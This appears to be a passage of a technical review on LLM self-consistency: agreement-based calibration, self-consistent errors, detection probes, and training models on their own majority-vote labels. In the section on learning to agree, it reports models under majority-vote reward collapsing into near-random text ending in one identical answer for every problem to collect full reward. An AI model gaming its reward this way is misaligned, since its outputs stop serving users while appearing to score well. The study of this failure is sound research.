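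Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, offer a method for when there are no known answers:

1. Draw two responses to each of many questions, and record whether their final answers match.
2. Compute a score for the first response, such as the average probability of its tokens.
3. Use isotonic regression to learn how often a second response agrees, given the score of the first.
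4. For a new question, draw one response and convert its score into expected agreement.

One match or mismatch is weak evidence about a question, but averaging over many questions with similar scores gives a reliable estimate. Zollo and colleagues report that this substantially improved calibration in tests of nine reasoning models, all with at most 14 billion parameters, on five math and question-answering tasks.

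Their guarantee covers expected agreement, not truth. For answers with a given confidence, they show that

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |expected agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − expected agreement|.

The method shrinks the first term on the right but can't change the second. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, agreement exceeded accuracy by about 0.4 on average, so even a perfect prediction of agreement would be badly overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* instead changes the model itself, using training that rewards consistency together with correctness.

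### Using agreement to abstain

A system that only needs to decide which questions to skip can rank them by agreement without converting agreement into probabilities. How well this works depends on the model. In Ding's audit, answering only when agreement was at least 0.8 cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompts from 42% to 28%, but left 41% of the questions unanswered. For GPT-4.1, the same threshold left 23% unanswered and lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%.

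Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model didn't help either, because the larger model was no more accurate on them. In a simulation on GPQA, this routing reached at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40%.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling, which only requires it to predict the result of a larger vote. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with no increase in the error rate.

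### Why a threshold fails on another task

Suppose that right answers reach an agreement of 0.8 in 90% of cases and wrong answers do so in 40%, whatever the task. A system accepts every answer that reaches 0.8. The share of accepted answers that are right still depends on how hard the task is:

| Model's accuracy on the task | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 69% |
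| 20% | 36% |

An agreement threshold that gives 95% accuracy on the easiest task would give 36% on the hardest, even though agreement separates right from wrong answers equally well on both.

In practice, the two rates also change. On a four-option question, the leading answer always gets at least a quarter of the votes, whereas votes on an open question can be spread over hundreds of answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89 on GPQA but 0.46 on AIME. Changing the temperature, prompt or model version can also shift agreement without changing accuracy by the same amount.

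More elaborate scores don't necessarily transfer better. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals and found that it gave no gain on tasks outside the training domain. The safest approach is to set the threshold using labeled questions from the system's intended task, and to recheck it whenever the questions or the model change.

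## Why do samples agree on the same wrong answer, and can this be detected?

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for these errors by comparing a model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and as a scattered error if any sample differed in meaning.

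Among nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer scattered errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The counts don't show that the same errors persist as models grow. A larger model may correct some self-consistent errors but, because it spreads its probability over fewer answers, turn some scattered errors into new self-consistent ones.

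The number of samples that agree also depends on the temperature. Suppose a one-token wrong answer has probability 0.8 at temperature 1, and the only other possible answer has probability 0.2. The wrong answer would appear in all 15 samples 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.94, and it would appear in all 15 samples 40% of the time.

### What happens to error detection

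Tan and colleagues tested several error detection methods on two sets of answers. One set mixed right answers with scattered errors, and the other mixed right answers with the same number of self-consistent errors. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the SciQ science questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

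| Method | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If all samples agree on every wrong answer, every wrong answer has zero entropy. Right answers with zero entropy then tie with the errors, and right answers with higher entropy look more doubtful than the errors. If a share f of the right answers has zero entropy, the AUROC is f/2, which can't exceed 0.5. We would expect an AUROC of 0.46 if 92% of the right answers were also unanimous. Some other combinations of model and test gave values above 0.5, up to 0.54, so the measured entropies of the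 wrong answers can't all have been exactly zero in those cases.

The drop for the probe is more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't require it. The probe uses the model's activations rather than samples, yet these errors were also harder for it to separate from right answers. The activations apparently carry less information about these errors, or at least less that a small classifier can extract.

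### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors and called for controlled experiments. Althoubi ran one on the effect of reasoning, using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that have a reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with a different model, because the two usually also differ in training data, size and much else. With the mode off, the models still write out a solution, but it averages about 1,400 tokens instead of 6,300.

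Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests, eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. For each problem, Althoubi calculated a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum covers all the wrong answers.

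Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10, and two of eight samples give it. Of the six wrong samples, four say 12, one says 15 and one says 18. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and a majority vote returns 12. If all six wrong samples had given different answers, the index would be 0 and the right answer would have won with two votes, even though accuracy per sample would still be 25%.

The table shows the average index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

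| Test | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC, another math contest | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same five sets of problems. The 95% interval excluded zero for only six of the ten differences, so the evidence is mainly that they are all in the same direction.

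On the three math tests, which have open-ended answers, the models also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning on. Across MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off.

Reasoning probably changes the distribution of a model's errors on a given problem. Errors could also look more concentrated because a model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, and the problems it still gets wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which a model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 without this restriction.

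The pattern also appeared across separate models. On MATH-500, all four reasoning setups in the study had an index above 0.45 and the other four had one below it, as Althoubi had predicted. But on the two multiple-choice tests, one of Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't have a reasoning mode, had a higher index than some reasoning models.

### Why voting doesn't lose overall

If reasoning models' wrong answers agree more often, voting should help those models less. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose less with reasoning, by 1.1 percentage points on average compared with 3.5 without it, but the reasoning models had only about 4% of the problems left to gain, while the others had about 14%. On the other four tests combined, voting removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and only 9% without it.

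Althoubi explains this by an opposing effect. How the errors are distributed matters only when right samples are in the minority, and reasoning makes that less common. With reasoning off, the two Qwen3 models had three or fewer right samples on 37% of problems, averaged over the tests. With reasoning on, the share was 14%. It fell in all ten comparisons, from 80% to 17% for the 8B model on AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond.

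Althoubi describes these as the problems a vote can decide, which is a little loose because they include problems with no right samples, where voting can't help. But problems with one to three right samples also became rarer. Each reasoning model had 47 to 107 of them, while each of the other models had 121 to 154.

On those problems, we can test directly whether concentrated errors make voting less accurate. The most common answer was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This fits the theory, but the gap could be due to chance, because reasoning models produce few such problems.

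Concentrated errors also make agreement a slightly worse confidence score. Turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement for the 8B model from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other tests. The 32B model showed similar drops. Althoubi suggests that error concentration explains why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed to identify questions on which voting hurts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna tested two small models without a reasoning mode.

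Luck limits detection too. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of questions and guesses among the options on the rest. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, where c is the chance of a lucky guess. A score computed from the model's own output can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was right 38.6% of the time. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the highest possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement between samples reached 0.605. A low AUROC on a hard multiple-choice test may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it seems.

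### Why confidence weights don't fix the vote

Giving confident samples more weight is a natural remedy that did not significantly improve on plain voting in any of the 280 combinations Althoubi tried. These combined seven weighting methods with eight models and five tests, using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and a probe on the model's activations. Before correction for the number of comparisons, five combinations had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

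Weighted and plain voting returned the same answer in 98.5% of about 65,600 decisions. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than 1.67 times that of the five, and samples for the same question rarely differ that much in confidence. When the weights did change the winner, the new answer was right only 56% of the time.

These results don't rule out a small benefit. On MATH-500, weighted votes were better by an average of 0.15 percentage points, which is too little to matter in practice. The study didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote, and it used only eight samples.

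### Is the agreement more than a preference for one answer?

Most samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model favors it, so that even independent samples often produce it. Or something else may make the samples in a batch correlated. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement the model's preference alone can explain.

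They used data with several batches of samples per question. For each batch whose majority answer was wrong:

1. They set that batch aside and used the other batches to estimate how often the model is right on the question and which wrong answers it favors.
2. They simulated new batches of independent votes with these probabilities.
3. They kept the simulated batches whose majority answer was also wrong.
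4. They divided the average agreement in these simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

They call this ratio the coverage. A coverage of 1 means that the preference fully explains the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models themselves and found a coverage between 1.00 and 1.06 on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. A further simulation confirmed that the slight excess over 1 comes from estimating the preferences from few samples. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, they reused the data from Ding's audit and found a coverage of 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME.

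The preference has to be specific to each question. When the simulation spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34–55% of GPT-4.1's index of agreement.

The gap between the open models and GPT-4.1 could come from the prompts, so I would not read it as a difference between the models. Samples drawn separately with the same model, prompt and settings are independent, so we should expect a coverage near 1 from any model. The GPT-4.1 batches, however, came from students who each wrote their own prompts. If half of the prompts led a model to give one wrong answer, 12, in 90% of samples and another, 15, in the rest, and the other half did the reverse, agreement in each batch would be about 0.9. Pooled over many batches, the two answers would be equally common, and simulated batches of 50 votes would have an agreement of only about 0.56. The coverage would then be 0.62,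 even though every sample was independent given its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the samples were collected. When they let preferences vary between batches, simulated agreement on AIME was higher than real agreement, so such variation is more than enough to explain the shortfall.

Samples can therefore agree on a wrong answer without any hidden link between them, but the decomposition doesn't show why a model favors one wrong answer to a particular question.

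### Where the preference comes from

One likely reason samples agree on the same wrong answer is a consistent mistake in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on math problems. Every problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another all the errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones the rule or random process could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

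In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with a consistent false rule. With the false rule, it was about 49% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

Voting would widen this difference. With random errors, the remaining 41% was spread over about a dozen possible wrong solutions on average, so the correct one would usually win easily, but with a consistent rule, a single wrong solution gets the other half and the vote is close to a coin toss. If the false version were more common in the training text than the true one, as with a popular misconception, we would expect the vote to favor the false one.

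Consistent errors don't always survive training. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, lost to the correct version, whose share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the experiment tells us more about mathematical rules than about single facts. Still, it shows that training on text can filter out random errors while keeping systematic ones, even when both are equally frequent.

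On multiple-choice tests, some of the agreement also depends on the order of the options, as Ding showed by shuffling them. Althoubi argues that position can't explain the effect of reasoning, because the weights and the options were the same in both modes. This is mostly convincing, but a long chain of reasoning could change how strongly a model responds to position, and only shuffling would rule that out. Position can't explain the rise on the math tests, which have no options.

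A third possible cause is that post-training makes the answer distribution more peaked. This can turn a weak preference for a wrong answer into a nearly unanimous one, though it doesn't by itself explain the preference. If the base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, a vote over many samples already returns the wrong answer, but the samples disagree enough to suggest a possible error. If later training raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.98, the vote returns the same answer and the samples barely disagree. Reasoning could have the same effect when different chains reach the same tempting conclusion.

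The causes probably work together. The training data and the question's format influence which wrong answer the model prefers, while later training and reasoning influence how often it repeats that answer. No study has measured how much each contributes to a current frontier model's errors.

### Reading a second model's activations

Detecting a self-consistent error requires evidence that is more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong. More samples from the same model can't provide this evidence.

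Tan and colleagues looked for such evidence in a second model. They feed it the question and the first model's answer, read its internal activations at the last token, and train a probe on them. The final error score combines the probes on the two models:

score = (1 − λ) · (score from the first model) + λ · (score from the second model).

They choose the weight λ on a separate set of questions. For self-consistent errors, the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5 14B on the trivia questions. The gains held when they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, which matters because a system in use will face new kinds of question. In that test, the AUROC for Llama on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

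The second model processes the answer only once, which takes much less computation than drawing 10 or 20 more samples. But the method needs labeled answers for training and access to both models' activations, which commercial services generally don't provide.

The improvement depends on the second model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the probe on its own activations scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 if it came from the same family and to 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879, but a probe on that model's activations alone scored 0.874. Much of the benefit from a large second model may therefore come from the additional knowledge stored in it. If so, a user who can run the larger model might do better to use it to answer the question.

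### How often do two models share an error?

Tan and colleagues tried a second model because they found that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made such an error. Yet Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that when several models got a MATH question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

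These figures have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model gets right. The 53% excludes questions that only one model gets wrong.

Suppose model A makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and model B gets 30 of them wrong. On 16 of those 30, B's usual answer is the same as A's, and on 10 of those 16, B gives that answer in every sample. The models then share a wrong answer on 53% of the questions they both miss, but B consistently repeats only 10% of A's self-consistent errors. The real figures also come from different models and subjects, so we can't derive one from the other.

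For checking an answer, the share of all A's errors that B repeats is the more useful number. Suppose A's unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, and B gives the same answer on 90% of those A gets right. The effect of B's agreement depends on how many of A's errors B repeats:

| Share of A's errors that B repeats | Chance that A is right if B agrees |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 80% |

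In the last row, B's agreement adds nothing. Some pairs of models may be close to this. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions on that leaderboard. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

Models can also share errors on specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because if each question had four options, 15 independent random guesses would include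 the right answer 98.7% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about using several models. It argues that agreement among independently trained models can select answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. In its theory, whether this works depends on the models' errors being uncorrelated. A developer should therefore measure how often a second model repeats the first one's errors on the intended task.

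### Asking about related facts

Another approach is to test whether the model also knows facts related to an answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, began with 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer after other agents in the prompt named Jacob Palis.

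They propose a score called neighbor-consistency belief. For each question, another language model writes related questions about the subject of the answer, and people and automatic checks verify them. There were about eight per question. The score is

S = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If the model always gets the original question right and gets four related ones right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or about 0.77. If it never gets one of them right, the score is zero.

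Among answers that were right in nearly every sample, those with high scores stayed correct more often after Xu and colleagues added messages from other agents. For Qwen3, accuracy fell by 17.6% among the top 35% by score and by 28.8% among the bottom 35%. For a reasoning version of the same model, it fell by 11.3% and 22.6%. Agreement among samples couldn't have separated these groups, because it was almost perfect in both.

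But the score can't yet be used to detect wrong consensus, because calculating it requires knowing the right answers to the original question and all the related ones. The tests also started from right answers, so they measured how well those answers withstand pressure, not whether wrong answers get low scores.

A version without known answers could check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent. If a model names the wrong author of a novel, its answers about that author's nationality and other books might conflict with what it says about the novel. This check might catch an isolated mistake, but it would miss a misconception whose false details all fit together.

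Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer in many different contexts, using 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong before. After training, it answered 93.0% correctly without misleading context and 60.6% with it. The best conventional training method reached 33.4% with misleading context. They warn that the same training could make a false answer harder to correct. The training makes answers more stable, and self-consistent errors are a problem because they are already stable.

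### Checking against something outside the model

A source that doesn't depend on the model's training can provide evidence that the model's samples can't. According to the study of Colombian law, gains must come from better models or from grounding answers in outside material. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also call for external grounding. The clearest measured success so far is in mathematics, where Ma and Zhang used programs to correct wrong votes.

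For factual questions, the equivalent is to look the answer up. This can expose a self-consistent error if the document is right and the model follows it. But in tests by Xu and colleagues, false claims in a document also led models to abandon right answers, and more authoritative sources did more damage. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced this damage, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes increased it. For one group of answers from Qwen2.5 32B, the drop in accuracy under pressure from other agents was 25.7% without step-by-step reasoning and 31.6% with it.

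A lookup system should also compare sources that got their information independently, since web pages can copy each other's mistakes.

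## What happens when a model is trained on its own consensus?

Majority voting and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding need many outputs for every question, and MBR decoding also has to compare them. The developer could instead do this computation during training. If a model learns to give the consensus answer directly, users can get much of the benefit of many samples from a single output.

### Training on MBR outputs

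Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried this on open-ended instructions in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. Their utility function was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade answers. Given the prompt, a candidate and another sample as the reference, it scores the candidate from 1 to 5. Scoring 30 candidates against each other takes nearly 900 judge calls per prompt.

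They trained two Llama 2 models in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned each base model on 3,000 example conversations so that it would follow instructions.
2. The model wrote 12 responses to each of 3,000 new prompts, and the judge scored every response against the others.
3. Direct preference optimization made the response with the highest average score more likely relative to the one with the lowest.
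4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 twice, each time with new prompts and the latest version of the model.

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often a judge model prefers a response to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench gives a grade from 1 to 10.

| | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training, greedy | 5.18% | 8.24% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
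| Before preference training, MBR | 9.99% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Trained on MBR choices, greedy | 8.86% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Trained on the judge's choices without references, greedy | 6.40% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |

After training, a single greedy output beat the earlier model's MBR output in three of the four comparisons and recovered about three quarters of the gain from MBR decoding in the other. Preference training was important. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the 7B model only to imitate the best response, it reached just 6.48% on AlpacaEval after three rounds.

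The last row shows that comparing samples helped, because the same judge was less useful when it graded each response separately. But the judge is a separate model with its own knowledge, so these models did not learn only from their own consensus. The scores also reflect the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o, not whether the answers are true, and the gains were generally larger for writing than for mathematics and coding.

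### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Majority voting needs no judge. In Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
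4. The training algorithm makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers again, so the labels can change during training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters also improved on AIME, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

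After training, a model's single answers can be more accurate than the original model's vote. On another math contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its 16-vote accuracy before training.

Some of the gains probably come from fixing simpler faults. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, lower than its 36.3% on the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on these problems, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. The original model may often have reached the token limit before finishing or failed to state its answer in a readable form.

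### The same reward for right and wrong majorities

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most common answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is true.

Suppose a model answers two questions, A and B, with the same probabilities: 0.5 for its most common answer, 0.3 for its second most common and a total of 0.2 for various others. The most common answer is right on question A, and the second most common is right on question B. Each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to the rest.

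| Rounds | Agreement on both questions | Chance of a right sample, A | Chance of a right sample, B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 49% |

The two questions produce the same votes, rewards and updates, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer is true. A vote over many samples gets A right and B wrong both before and after training, even though average accuracy rises, which makes the training look successful. Training also removes the disagreement that showed the model was unsure. Agreement rises from 0.50, which matched the vote's accuracy, to 0.94, which overstates it by 0.44.

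Zuo and colleagues argue that rewards can be reliable even when labels are not. On AIME, the majority label was at first right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still gets the correct reward of zero, which they call a "lucky hit."

Training can still reinforce a wrong answer when most of the rewards are correct. If two of ten samples share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, then seven of the ten rewards are correct. But the other three matter most, because they make the repeated wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

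*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during this kind of training. Overall, performance got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These counts make the training look worse than it was, because they don't include gains in reliability on problems the model already tended to solve.

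Early in training, the right answer won about 58% of the votes on the problems that this Llama model ended up getting worse at or never learned. By the final third, it won almost none. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage without using known answers. They weakened updates while the majority answer was still changing, gave small rewards to common minority answers, and skipped many updates on disputed problems once they had settled. This raised the model's average accuracy on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%.

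### Learning to agree on anything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with a majority-vote reward. When it was trained on two sets of math problems, its best accuracy on separate tests roughly matched that of a model trained with known answers. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward rose sharply.

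Eventually the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the full reward because identical answers always match the majority. Training with known answers wouldn't reward this, because no single answer is right for every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures. Among the models first tested, majority-vote rewards brought lasting improvement only to those with extra mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved briefly on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. The researchers made the method work for a Llama model by first training it on worked solutions with correct final answers, so the process still relied on outside labels.

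*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of TTRL's developers, found that performance consistently rose and then fell when models were rewarded for their own agreement or confidence. The timing of the fall depended mainly on what the model knew beforehand. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few questions, the model soon settles on an answer to each one, leaving little to reinforce.

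Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. The second was to take the labels from the original model and keep them fixed. This stabilized training because the model could no longer match every label by giving the same answer to every problem. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse even when they selected those problems by agreement among the model's answers alone. Neither of the last two can correct a label that is wrong from the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses outside tools to check popular answers before rewarding them.

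### How wrong labels can still teach something

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how training on majority answers can beat the original vote, which would be impossible if training only reinforced the majority answer to each question. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because those pushes mostly cancel, while the shared effects of the right labels add up.

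Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of the expected updates under majority labels and under known answers, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models they tested. They then corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards. Random corruption left the similarity at about 1, but corruption by a shared rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. When the shared rule corrupted about 31%, the similarity fell to −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

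They also trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each kind of label. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems before training. After training with majority labels, it was right on 13 of them, although the model never trained on these problems. That is about three times as many as new samples alone would produce.

The two runs still ended in different places:

| Change over 20 steps | Majority labels | Known answers |
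|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500, one sample | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy on MATH-500, 64 votes | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |
| Share of training samples that match the majority, minus share that are right | 0.09 → 0.15 | stayed at 0.09–0.10 |

Training on majority labels gave nearly all of the single-sample gain but only about a quarter of the voting gain. Most of the improvement came from making one sample about as good as a vote, which was the original motive. But agreement also began to exceed accuracy by a wider margin, long before the step count at which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. Someone who later uses this model's agreement as a confidence score will therefore tend to trust its answers too much.

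Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when errors follow a common pattern, as with widespread misconceptions. They tested only mathematics problems, so the favorable result may not extend to factual questions.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses known answers to reward agreement among right samples and disagreement among wrong ones. The method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), draws eight samples per question. If s is the share of the other seven that give the same answer as a sample, its reward is

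- 1 + λs if the answer is right
- λ(1 − s) if the answer is wrong.

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. With λ = 1, eight samples might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | CSR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Common wrong answer | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Another wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average CSR reward is 0.89, so training makes the right answer more likely and the common wrong answer less likely. It also slightly favors isolated wrong answers, which helps spread the errors across different answers.

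In a test without the extra 1 for a right answer, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model that is usually wrong can get a high reward just by making its wrong answers differ. Even with the extra 1, an isolated wrong answer gets a higher reward than an isolated right one once λ exceeds 1. This may be one reason CSR raises accuracy less than a reward for correctness alone does.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and three other sets. They converted the semantic entropy of 16 samples into a confidence score that equals 1 when all samples agree and 1/k when they split evenly over k answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

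| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Original model | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.705 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.809 |
| CSR | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.913 |
| **Average of the other three sets** | | | |
| Original model | 49.2% | 0.132 | 0.762 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 49.6% | 0.162 | 0.753 |
| CSR | 48.4% | 0.111 | 0.808 |

CSR cut calibration error on HotpotQA by about two thirds. On the other datasets, the improvement was much smaller for Llama, but average error fell from 0.244 to 0.109 for Qwen and from 0.182 to 0.141 for Mistral. Accuracy on those datasets changed by about one point or less for all three models.

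Training Llama with known answers and a reward for correctness alone made its calibration worse on the other three sets. This result fits the wider evidence that ordinary post-training often harms calibration. A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, so it doesn't discourage wrong samples from agreeing.

The improvement also appeared with four other ways of computing confidence from the same samples. CSR beat both the original models and those rewarded for correctness alone in 23 of 24 comparisons of average ECE or AUROC. The training therefore seems to have changed the answers themselves, making agreement among them better evidence of truth.

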